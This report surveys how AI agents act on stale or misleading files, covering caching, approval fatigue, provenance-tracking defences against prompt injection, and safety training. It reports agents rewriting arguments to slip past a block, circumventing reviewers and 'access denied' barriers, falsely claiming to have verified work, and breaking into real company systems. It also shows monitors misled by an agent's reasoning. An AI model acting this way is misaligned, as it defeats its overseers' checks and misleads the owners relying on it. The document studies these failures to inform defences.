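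Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a program that decides whether an agent should act, check or decline. On simulated tasks, letting every action through caused harm in 66.7% of cases. Checking everything reduced this to 23.7%, while their program let through no harmful actions and used 38% fewer resources on checks. But an action went ahead in only 44% of cases. In a second simulated environment, 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action.

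### Expiry times as a shortcut

Few agents know r, q or L well enough to use them in a calculation. A simpler method is to give each file an expiry time and check it only after that time has passed. Signed update metadata and web caches work this way.

The web's caching standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9111*, defines a page's freshness lifetime as the time between when the server generates the page and when the page expires. The server can set this lifetime with an instruction called `max-age` or by giving an expiry date. A cache may reuse its copy of the page without contacting the server while the copy's age is below its lifetime. After that, the cache normally checks with the server whether the page has changed. If the server replies "304 Not Modified", the cache can keep its copy without downloading the page again.

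If the server gives no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page last edited 100 days ago would count as fresh for 10 days. The estimate relies on the reasonable guess that a page unchanged for a long time won't change soon. "Fresh" in this standard means only that the copy hasn't expired, so a fresh copy can be out of date.

How long an agent can reuse a stored result varies widely. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that a result from an encyclopedia may be good for weeks, while a financial price may expire in seconds. The method in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a full calculation of whether a check is worthwhile. It reuses a stored result only if the estimated chance that the result is stale falls below a set limit.

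The main weakness of an expiry time is that whoever sets it usually doesn't know what the reader will do with the file. In the example above, the right lifetime was 3.5 days for a small loss and 48 minutes for a large one. HTTP partly solves this by letting the reader ask for a copy below a certain age, or for one the cache has just confirmed with the server, although caches don't have to comply. A server can also mark a page `must-revalidate`, which forbids caches from reusing an expired copy without checking it. The standard reserves this for cases where a missed check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails. If the cache can't reach the server, it must return an error instead of the old copy. Before a consequential action, an agent should likewise check any expired copy, and report an error if it can't.

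### When the estimates are wrong

Cho and Garcia-Molina found that the random-change model closely predicted the times between changes for web pages that changed every ten days on average. They visited each page only once a day, so they couldn't test the model on pages that change more often than that, and they acknowledge that it may not fit pages that change on a regular schedule.

Companies often change their systems in bursts. Suppose a company changes twelve settings during a weekend migration and none for the rest of the year. That averages about one change every 30 days, which implies a 0.1% chance that a 48-minute-old file is out of date, but during that weekend the chance is 18%. An agent should therefore treat a migration, a new software release or an unexpected error as a reason to check, however recent the file is.

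Wrong estimates of r can also waste checks on the wrong files. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) gave agents notes about simulated worlds that changed without warning, and each check used a step the agent could have used for its task. A schedule based on assumed lifetimes succeeded on 68.3% of the relevant steps when the assumptions were about right, but on only 46.7% when they were wrong. Their own method, which updates its estimates from what the agent sees during ordinary work, stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. Agents that checked at every opportunity used 70.7% of their steps on checks and still did 4.5 points worse than agents using the new method under a strict limit.

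The loss, L, is often the hardest quantity to estimate. No estimate in minutes is convincing for the loss of a customer database with no backup, and if L is large enough, the rule justifies a check before every action. The calculation is then no longer useful, and the agent should always check, or decline to act if the only available check is unreliable. The owner can help more by reducing the loss, for instance by keeping a tested backup.

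### When the check is a person

Many harnesses rely on the user as the last check by asking for approval before they run a command. People who see many such requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best measurement of how often people refuse a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the fall, but most testers missed the danger even at the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic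 also published the result to support replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

In the earlier example with a 1,000-minute loss, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.05 raises the file age at which a one-minute review becomes worthwhile from 48 minutes to about 14.5 hours. A stale file is probably also harder to spot than a dangerous command. The rule leaves out the effect of unnecessary requests, each of which makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next real problem.

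Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say it (70%) than those who didn't (43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved.

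Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough to make people catch an agent's overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant, which attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond its task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of their rules were "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

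What an approval request tells the user also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests saving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

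People do reject requests when they have something to judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those permission requests are harmless, though, and people may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. At the bookshop, a request to "run cleanup.py" would give the owner nothing to examine. The agent could instead ask to delete 200 accounts from the live database because they don't appear in a customer list exported in March, so that the owner could see both the target and the age of the file.

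## Can the software around an agent track origins and block actions?

A harness can record where each part of a command came from and block the command if a source isn't trustworthy enough. Researchers built most of these systems to counter prompt injection, and the systems blocked most attacks in published tests. A legitimate file that has gone out of date is harder to catch because its source is trustworthy.

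### How a harness follows a value

The general method has three steps:

1. The harness labels each input with its source, such as the user, a colleague's file or an unknown web page.
2. When the agent combines inputs, the result gets the labels of all of them.
3. When the agent proposes a tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels on the call's arguments, which are the values it passes to the tool. The program allows the call, holds it for approval or refuses it.

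Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, take the second step from a 1976 model of secure information flow. For two inputs a and b, it amounts to

labels(result) = labels(a) ∪ labels(b)

so mixing a doubtful source with a good one never removes the doubtful label.

Suppose a colleague at the bookshop wrote a note in March identifying the old test database as db-4471. In May the developers made that database the live one, but nobody updated the note. In June the owner asks the agent to delete the old test database. The agent finds the note and proposes to delete db-4471. The action comes from the owner's request, but the identifier comes from the note. The software would allow the call if its rules permitted deletion targets from colleagues' files, but would hold it if they permitted targets only from the owner, even if the model had not detected a problem.

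Labels do little good if only the model sees them. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model a stored note marked as untrusted, together with the security warning used by the agent OpenClaw. The note described a scheduled task and contained an attacker's web address. When the owner asked for that task, the model set it up with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), Liao, Pan and colleagues showed an agent the history of each file it read. This lowered the attack success rate only from 77.4% to 73.3%.

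### CaMeL: planning before reading

In CaMeL, a 2025 design that later systems often use for comparison, one model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing the untrusted text, and a separate model handles that text. The software controls which data can reach which tool. Under this design, the March note could supply an identifier but couldn't add another deletion to the plan.

This protection also stops a lot of legitimate work. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of legitimate runs through. A run took 26.6 seconds on average, about six times as long as with the paper's own system. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with three models on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Agents completed 35% to 60% of the tasks, compared with 63% to 76% without a defense. The tasks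 in AgentDyn are more open-ended, which makes it harder to write a plan in advance that allows for what the agent will learn along the way. Agents using CaMeL completed less than 4% of them.

Both teams were promoting rival systems. They agree that CaMeL is costly but disagree about how well it protects against attacks. In Li and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the most effective group of attacks still succeeded 28% of the time with one of the three models and 36% with another.

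### Who supplies the labels

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents did and why. It distinguishes records that the harness logs during the run, records that a person or model infers afterward, and records that the agent declares itself. Declared records are the weakest, because an agent can cite a file it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. A more detailed log can show that the agent opened the March note before proposing the deletion, but to show that the note determined the identifier, someone would have to rerun the agent without the note or track the data through every step.

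In Agent-Sentry, the harness first adds fields to each tool where the agent must declare every argument's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The harness then checks these declarations against the text. If the agent attributed db-4471 to the owner's request, the harness would find that the request doesn't contain it.

A trained classifier uses this information and the order of the tool calls to allow a call, block it or mark it as unclear. For unclear calls, the system checks a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. If the call is still unclear, a second language model compares it with the user's request.

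Sequeira and Iqbal tested this by replaying 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents. Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the second model. On tasks from existing benchmarks that it hadn't been trained on, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs, or 79.1% when simple rules replaced the classifier. Many of those tasks ask the agent to find a detail in a file and act on it, as the bookshop's owner did. The 95.1% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a version fitted and tested on the same runs. Replays can't show whether an agent could have finished its task another way after a refusal.

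In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the harness labels each incoming message with the channel, person and device it came from, and the model can't write labels. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context, and an input with no label counts as untrusted. Actions with lasting or outside effects can go ahead only if every source is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action on a separate device. Each approval expires and works only once.

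They prove that no other such action can get through if certain conditions hold, including that the harness monitors every read and write. Their code passes 42 tests, but they have not yet measured how many attacks it stops, how often it raises false alarms or how much work it prevents. False alarms could be frequent because one email from a stranger would label every later action in the session. The owner would have to approve each one, which could cause approval fatigue.

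### When the model rewrites what it read

Some systems look for copied text instead of labeling everything in the context. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text the agent has read, then searches for them in later commands. This can work well for identifiers, which an agent has to copy exactly, but it can miss text the agent has reworded.

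In one AGATE test, a file falsely claimed that the user had given standing permission to delete a mailbox. AGATE refused the agent's call because it contained text from the file. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and its call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was a stand-in, so no mailbox was deleted. PACE, the system built by Li and colleagues, recognizes copies in several encodings but misses paraphrases, translations and text split into fragments.

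Text matching also misses influence that leaves no copied text. Suppose the March note described the test database only as the smaller of the shop's two databases. The agent could list both databases and copy the smaller one's identifier. Text matching would trace that identifier to the live system, even though the note determined the choice. Maloyan and Namiot's rule would still attach the note's label to the call, because the note was in the context. Their rule therefore catches more hidden influence than text matching, but also produces more false alarms.

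Summaries cause a similar problem across sessions. If the agent copied db-4471 into its own notes in April, the harness could record the agent as the source and lose the link to the colleague's note. Under Maloyan and Namiot's design, a summary keeps the labels of everything it summarizes. Liao and colleagues' SkillRelayGuard reconstructs such links at the end of each session. A separate model proposes which instructions or scripts led to each file and must cite evidence from the session's records. The harness rejects any citation it can't find there and stores each file's history with the file's hash outside the agent's workspace.

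### What cautious rules cost

AGATE refused at least one step in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from false matches on file names, and one stopped a transfer that the configured rule did forbid. The test didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. Four earlier false alarms disappeared when AGATE stopped scanning the agent's descriptions of its commands, which often repeated text the agent had just read.

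PACE provides the clearest evidence that origin alone is a poor basis for a decision. One of its checks determines whether untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe action, and another determines whether the user's request authorizes the action's effects. Li and colleagues tested the checks separately and together on 1,167 cases with one model. The table shows the results for two sets of tasks.

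| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Origin only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorization only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The origin check stopped the attacks because it blocked nearly every call. The authorization check stopped almost as many attacks while letting far more work through. The full system does better than the origin check alone because it can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorizes it.

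On the full benchmarks, PACE lowered task success by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent. It had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But on the smaller set in the table, it halved the number of AgentDyn tasks completed, so the drop in task success depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

A fixed list of permitted values is simpler than tracking origins, but it can't take the reason for an action into account. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of an email address that is the correct recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, so a list has to either allow it in both cases or block it in both. Progent, an earlier system that relies on such rules, blocked 97.7% of attacks in their tests but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs.

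The harness also has to be able to block a call. AGATE could block calls in DeepSeek Harness, but the connection its developers tested in the OpenCode harness could only record what it found.

### Advice that the agent can override

SkillRelayGuard leaves the final decision to the agent. When the agent reads a file, the system adds the file's history to the context, with a reminder that requests inside the file don't count as the user's permission. Before certain operations, a separate model compares the proposed action with the user's task and the original materials. It then gives the agent reasons, evidence and suggested corrections. The agent can change, drop or confirm the action.

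Liao and colleagues tested this on 270 attack cases, each with two sessions. Files from the first session remained available in the second, but the conversation did not. Some attacks planted instructions in a file, and others planted false facts, such as an open issue recorded as resolved. Across three agents, attack success fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, while task completion rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. Task completion may have risen partly because correcting a false record also helps the agent do the job properly.

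Most of the improvement came from the review. In a separate comparison on Codex, the review alone cut attack success from 77.4% to 25.9%, and adding the files' histories cut it to 17.4%. The whole system accounted for 4.3% of the tokens and 40.2% of the running time, or about 92 seconds per case. Because every case contained an attack, the results don't show how often the reviewer would flag harmless work.

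### Which systems would stop the deletion?

The March note contains no planted instruction, and its author is a trusted colleague. The table shows how each system would probably treat the deletion of db-4471, based on the system's design rather than on tests.

| System | What it checks | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Whether data from the note may reach the deletion tool | Depends on the policy for notes |
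| Agent-Sentry | Whether the identifier's source and the owner's request fit the call | Allowed if the call reaches the second model |
| Maloyan and Namiot's gate | Whether every source is trusted | Allowed if the owner trusts the colleague |
| AGATE | Whether the tool is permitted and the copied text may go there | Allowed if the operator has permitted the tool and trusts the note |
| PACE | Whether the request authorizes deleting this particular database | Refused only if the permission excludes db-4471 |
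| SkillRelayGuard | Whether the original materials support the action | Questioned only if those materials mention the change in May |

Agent-Sentry's second model checks whether a value comes from a passage that gives orders or claims authority in a file that would normally contain only description. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one could get through. An outdated note written in good faith would also get through, because it too contains only ordinary description.

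PACE comes closer to checking for change. Before a call runs, it freezes the arguments and stores each one as a value or as a reference to a specific version of a resource. If it can't do either for an argument, it blocks the call. It also cancels the call if the recorded state changes before the call runs. This narrows the gap between check and use, as a conditional write does, but it wouldn't catch the change to the database's role, which happened in May, before the agent started. The version that Li and colleagues tested also has two other limits: it tracks changes only within one running process, and it misses changes made through channels the harness doesn't monitor.

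SkillRelayGuard's reviewer is the most likely to catch a wrong fact because it compares files with their sources. In one test, draft release notes repeated a false claim that no problems remained. The reviewer advised holding the notes, and the agent corrected them after rereading the original records. The reviewer gives priority to copies saved before the work began. This protects against tampering during the task, but those copies may be as old as the March note. Liao and colleagues warn that a traceable history doesn't make a file's contents correct.

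Grigorev's accident would be harder for these systems to catch. `terraform destroy` takes its targets from the state file, so a program that checked only the command's arguments would find no identifier to trace. The harness would have to treat the state file as an input and list every resource in it before allowing the command.

### A label for age

A source label can stay the same forever, since who wrote a note and when will not change. An age label has to record when someone last confirmed the fact against the live system, and it becomes less reassuring as time passes. The expiry times in AGATE and in Maloyan and Namiot's design apply to approvals, not to the data behind them. AGATE's approvals last 30 minutes by default, but a call approved a minute ago can still use an identifier recorded in March.

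Age labels also need a different rule from origin labels when inputs are combined. A result should keep the origin labels of all its sources, but only the oldest of their confirmation dates. The agent's note about 4,800 customers would then keep the date of the March export.

A label can also record that a fact has been withdrawn. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a relation for marking a stored record as no longer usable, which requires authority and information about time. The developers who put db-4471 into service in May could have marked the note this way, but only if they knew about the note or the harness had linked it to the database.

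With age labels, a harness could hold any deletion whose target nobody had confirmed since the task began, and look the target up itself. The lookup would succeed because db-4471 still exists, so the harness would also have to compare the rest of the reply with the request. The owner asked for the deletion of a test database, but the reply would show one with real customers and orders from that morning. A program that only checked for the identifier in the live system's reply could wrongly label it as confirmed.

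## Can agents be trained to check before they act?

Training has made recent agents less likely to destroy data or ignore a restriction, but there is much less evidence that it makes them check a file before relying on it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely, so a model learns to check only if checking leads to better scores.

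### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. If it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask the user before taking any action that could cause harm. In one example, a user asks for help with a security procedure on the company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The model should point out those steps and ask whether the user wants them.

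The instructions in that example are obviously bad security, but a page that is merely out of date, like the one at Amazon, may contain nothing so suspicious.

OpenAI's rules on side effects are more useful against stale files because they apply even when nothing looks suspicious. Before an irreversible step, the model should try to limit the damage a failed plan could do, for instance by backing up the current state or doing a dry run. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. At the bookshop, a dry run would have shown the 200 newest customers among those to be deleted, and a backup would have let the owner restore them.

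The Model Spec also requires models to treat the effects of their actions as real, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. That exception is risky if the instruction is wrong. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This could help with requests that assume an outdated fact. Even the best model in Chao and colleagues' tests usually accepted such assumptions.

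Anthropic distinguishes between gaps that an agent can fill through research and questions of preference that only the user can answer. It trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which sets out how it should behave, encourages the same habit. But an agent can usually look up whether a file is current. The bookshop's owner remembers exporting the customer list and might confirm that it is the right one without knowing how many people have joined since.

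Both companies also warn against agents stopping too often. Anthropic notes that an agent loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it pauses at every question. OpenAI notes that repeated requests about trivial actions can lead to approval fatigue.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the abilities and safety tests of Astra, released in September, and compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of tests put the models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and items that were easy to confuse. Every task had a safe solution.

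OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes with and without that policy in their instructions.

| Outcome | Sol, without | Sol, with | Astra, without | Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
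| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, which suggests that training can do more than a written instruction. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training Astra to be careful. The results also classify outcomes by type of harm, so they don't show how often a model picked the wrong target or relied on an outdated record.

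OpenAI also tested whether models misreport their own work, including by claiming to have verified something when they had not. On coding tasks chosen to provoke such claims, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. In another test, Sol failed to mention that the search tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. Such false reports are dangerous before a deletion, because an owner who reads "I compared the list with the live database" has little reason to check again.

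Two tests that OpenAI built after training Astra give some evidence that the improvement carries over to new situations. In one, after a reviewing model blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, when the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but an obstacle of this kind came just before the deletion at PocketOS.

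OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI cautions that zero failures in one test doesn't establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere, partly because models can recognize when they are being tested.

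### When the briefing was wrong

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Although the prompts came from a legitimate source and nobody had tampered with them, they were wrong about the live system. The models could have discovered this from the replies they were getting.

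Claude Mythos 5 received many such clues. Anthropic later showed each tool output from its run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the conversation, and asked whether the output came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of cases, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model was busy with its task. Still, it shows that the model could usually recognize the evidence when it considered each piece separately.

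Recognizing the evidence was not enough to change what the model did. Anthropic replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added stronger signs that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead with the plan in about 45%, much as before. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

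An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It counted 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that was shown each piece of evidence separately put the figure at 66%. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the same false conclusion 75% of the time. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, but Anthropic judged that the model had interpreted it in a way that let it continue the task.

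The same model behaved very differently when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays from the point where its assigned target had gone offline, the model gave up within four turns every time.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had found a real company, but assumed the exercise included this company because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, the model engaged with the company's website about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed the rate, to 67%, because the model already believed the company was real and its mistake was about permission. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

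Reminders also lost their effect quickly. In one test, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. A reminder to verify the target is therefore likely to work better just before a deletion than at the start of a long session.

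These findings come from a few unusual runs, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Anthropic has tested one kind of training that could help. It adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

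Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with an early set of impossible tasks and another without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy, but it now thinks that this evidence was misleading and that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

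In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through, using a wider range of such tasks. It then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios that the training had not included. Another model scored how far each model's reasoning twisted the evidence or the rules, from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new version about 2.8. The training had rewarded stopping at an obstacle, so the better reasoning in these scenarios suggests that its effect extended to other situations. The experiment did not measure whether the model checked more.

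Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on a similar test. In a simulated version of the security exercise, they took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning correctly described the environment as fake, so the rates don't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

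Training may also have encouraged the original mistake. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by assuming it was in a simulation in about 0.025% of its training episodes. The behavior became less common as training went on. Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the incidents.

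### Rewarding an agent for keeping facts current

*Supersede* used a more direct reward for current information. In its tests, a model reads a series of conversations one at a time and rewrites its notes after each. The notes can hold only 300 characters, and the model can't go back to earlier conversations. At the end, it answers a question about a fact that has changed. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full conversations, but 77% with only its notes. One model's notes no longer included the number of Korean restaurants the user had tried, so it replied that the user hadn't mentioned any.

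In a small test of GPT-4.1-mini with 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two conversations to 48. Raising the limit on the notes in proportion left accuracy at 28%.

The training experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and 2,000 invented histories. The model earned a point if its final answer gave the current value. The training software can also subtract points for outdated answers, but this run didn't use that option. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97 during training.

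On real conversations the model hadn't seen, its score rose from 7 correct answers out of 78 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). A gain of six questions in a single training run is weak evidence that the skill carried over. GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.7% on the same questions without this training.

A model trained this way learns to keep the latest value it has been given, but not to check whether that value is still right, because the test provides nothing to query. *Supersede* also describes LongRLVR, a method that rewards a model for choosing relevant evidence within a long document. That is closer to rewarding a search for evidence, but a relevant passage can still be out of date.

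None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent checks a file it has found. Researchers could test this by giving an agent files that are sometimes stale or describe another system, and a live system that it can query, with a small penalty for each query. The reward would depend on whether the final action was right for the live system. Many of the files would have to be correct, or the agent could score well by distrusting all of them. Testing it afterward with unfamiliar kinds of files would show whether it had learned to check or only to recognize the training examples.

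### Training compared with fixed rules

Training can prepare an agent for problems nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a program might find no errors in the bookshop's newsletter list, while a well-trained agent could realize that such a list may leave people out. But training makes good behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Astra still tried to get around barriers in 19% of runs, and successful runs don't make up for one that loses a company's database.

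A fixed rule in the harness applies even when the agent has reached a false conclusion. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That isolation was a fixed rule, but it was not working, although the prompts described it as working. So people have to test that such rules are in force, just as they have to test backups.

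A second model that reviews actions is less predictable than a fixed rule, but it can judge situations the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic ran records of three of the incidents through the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which examines actions before they run. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like a normal security exercise. A block is more effective when the agent has been trained to respect it. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar.

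The reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent. Another of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions and flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer should check the command and the live system's replies before a deletion, not just the agent's explanation of why the deletion is safe.
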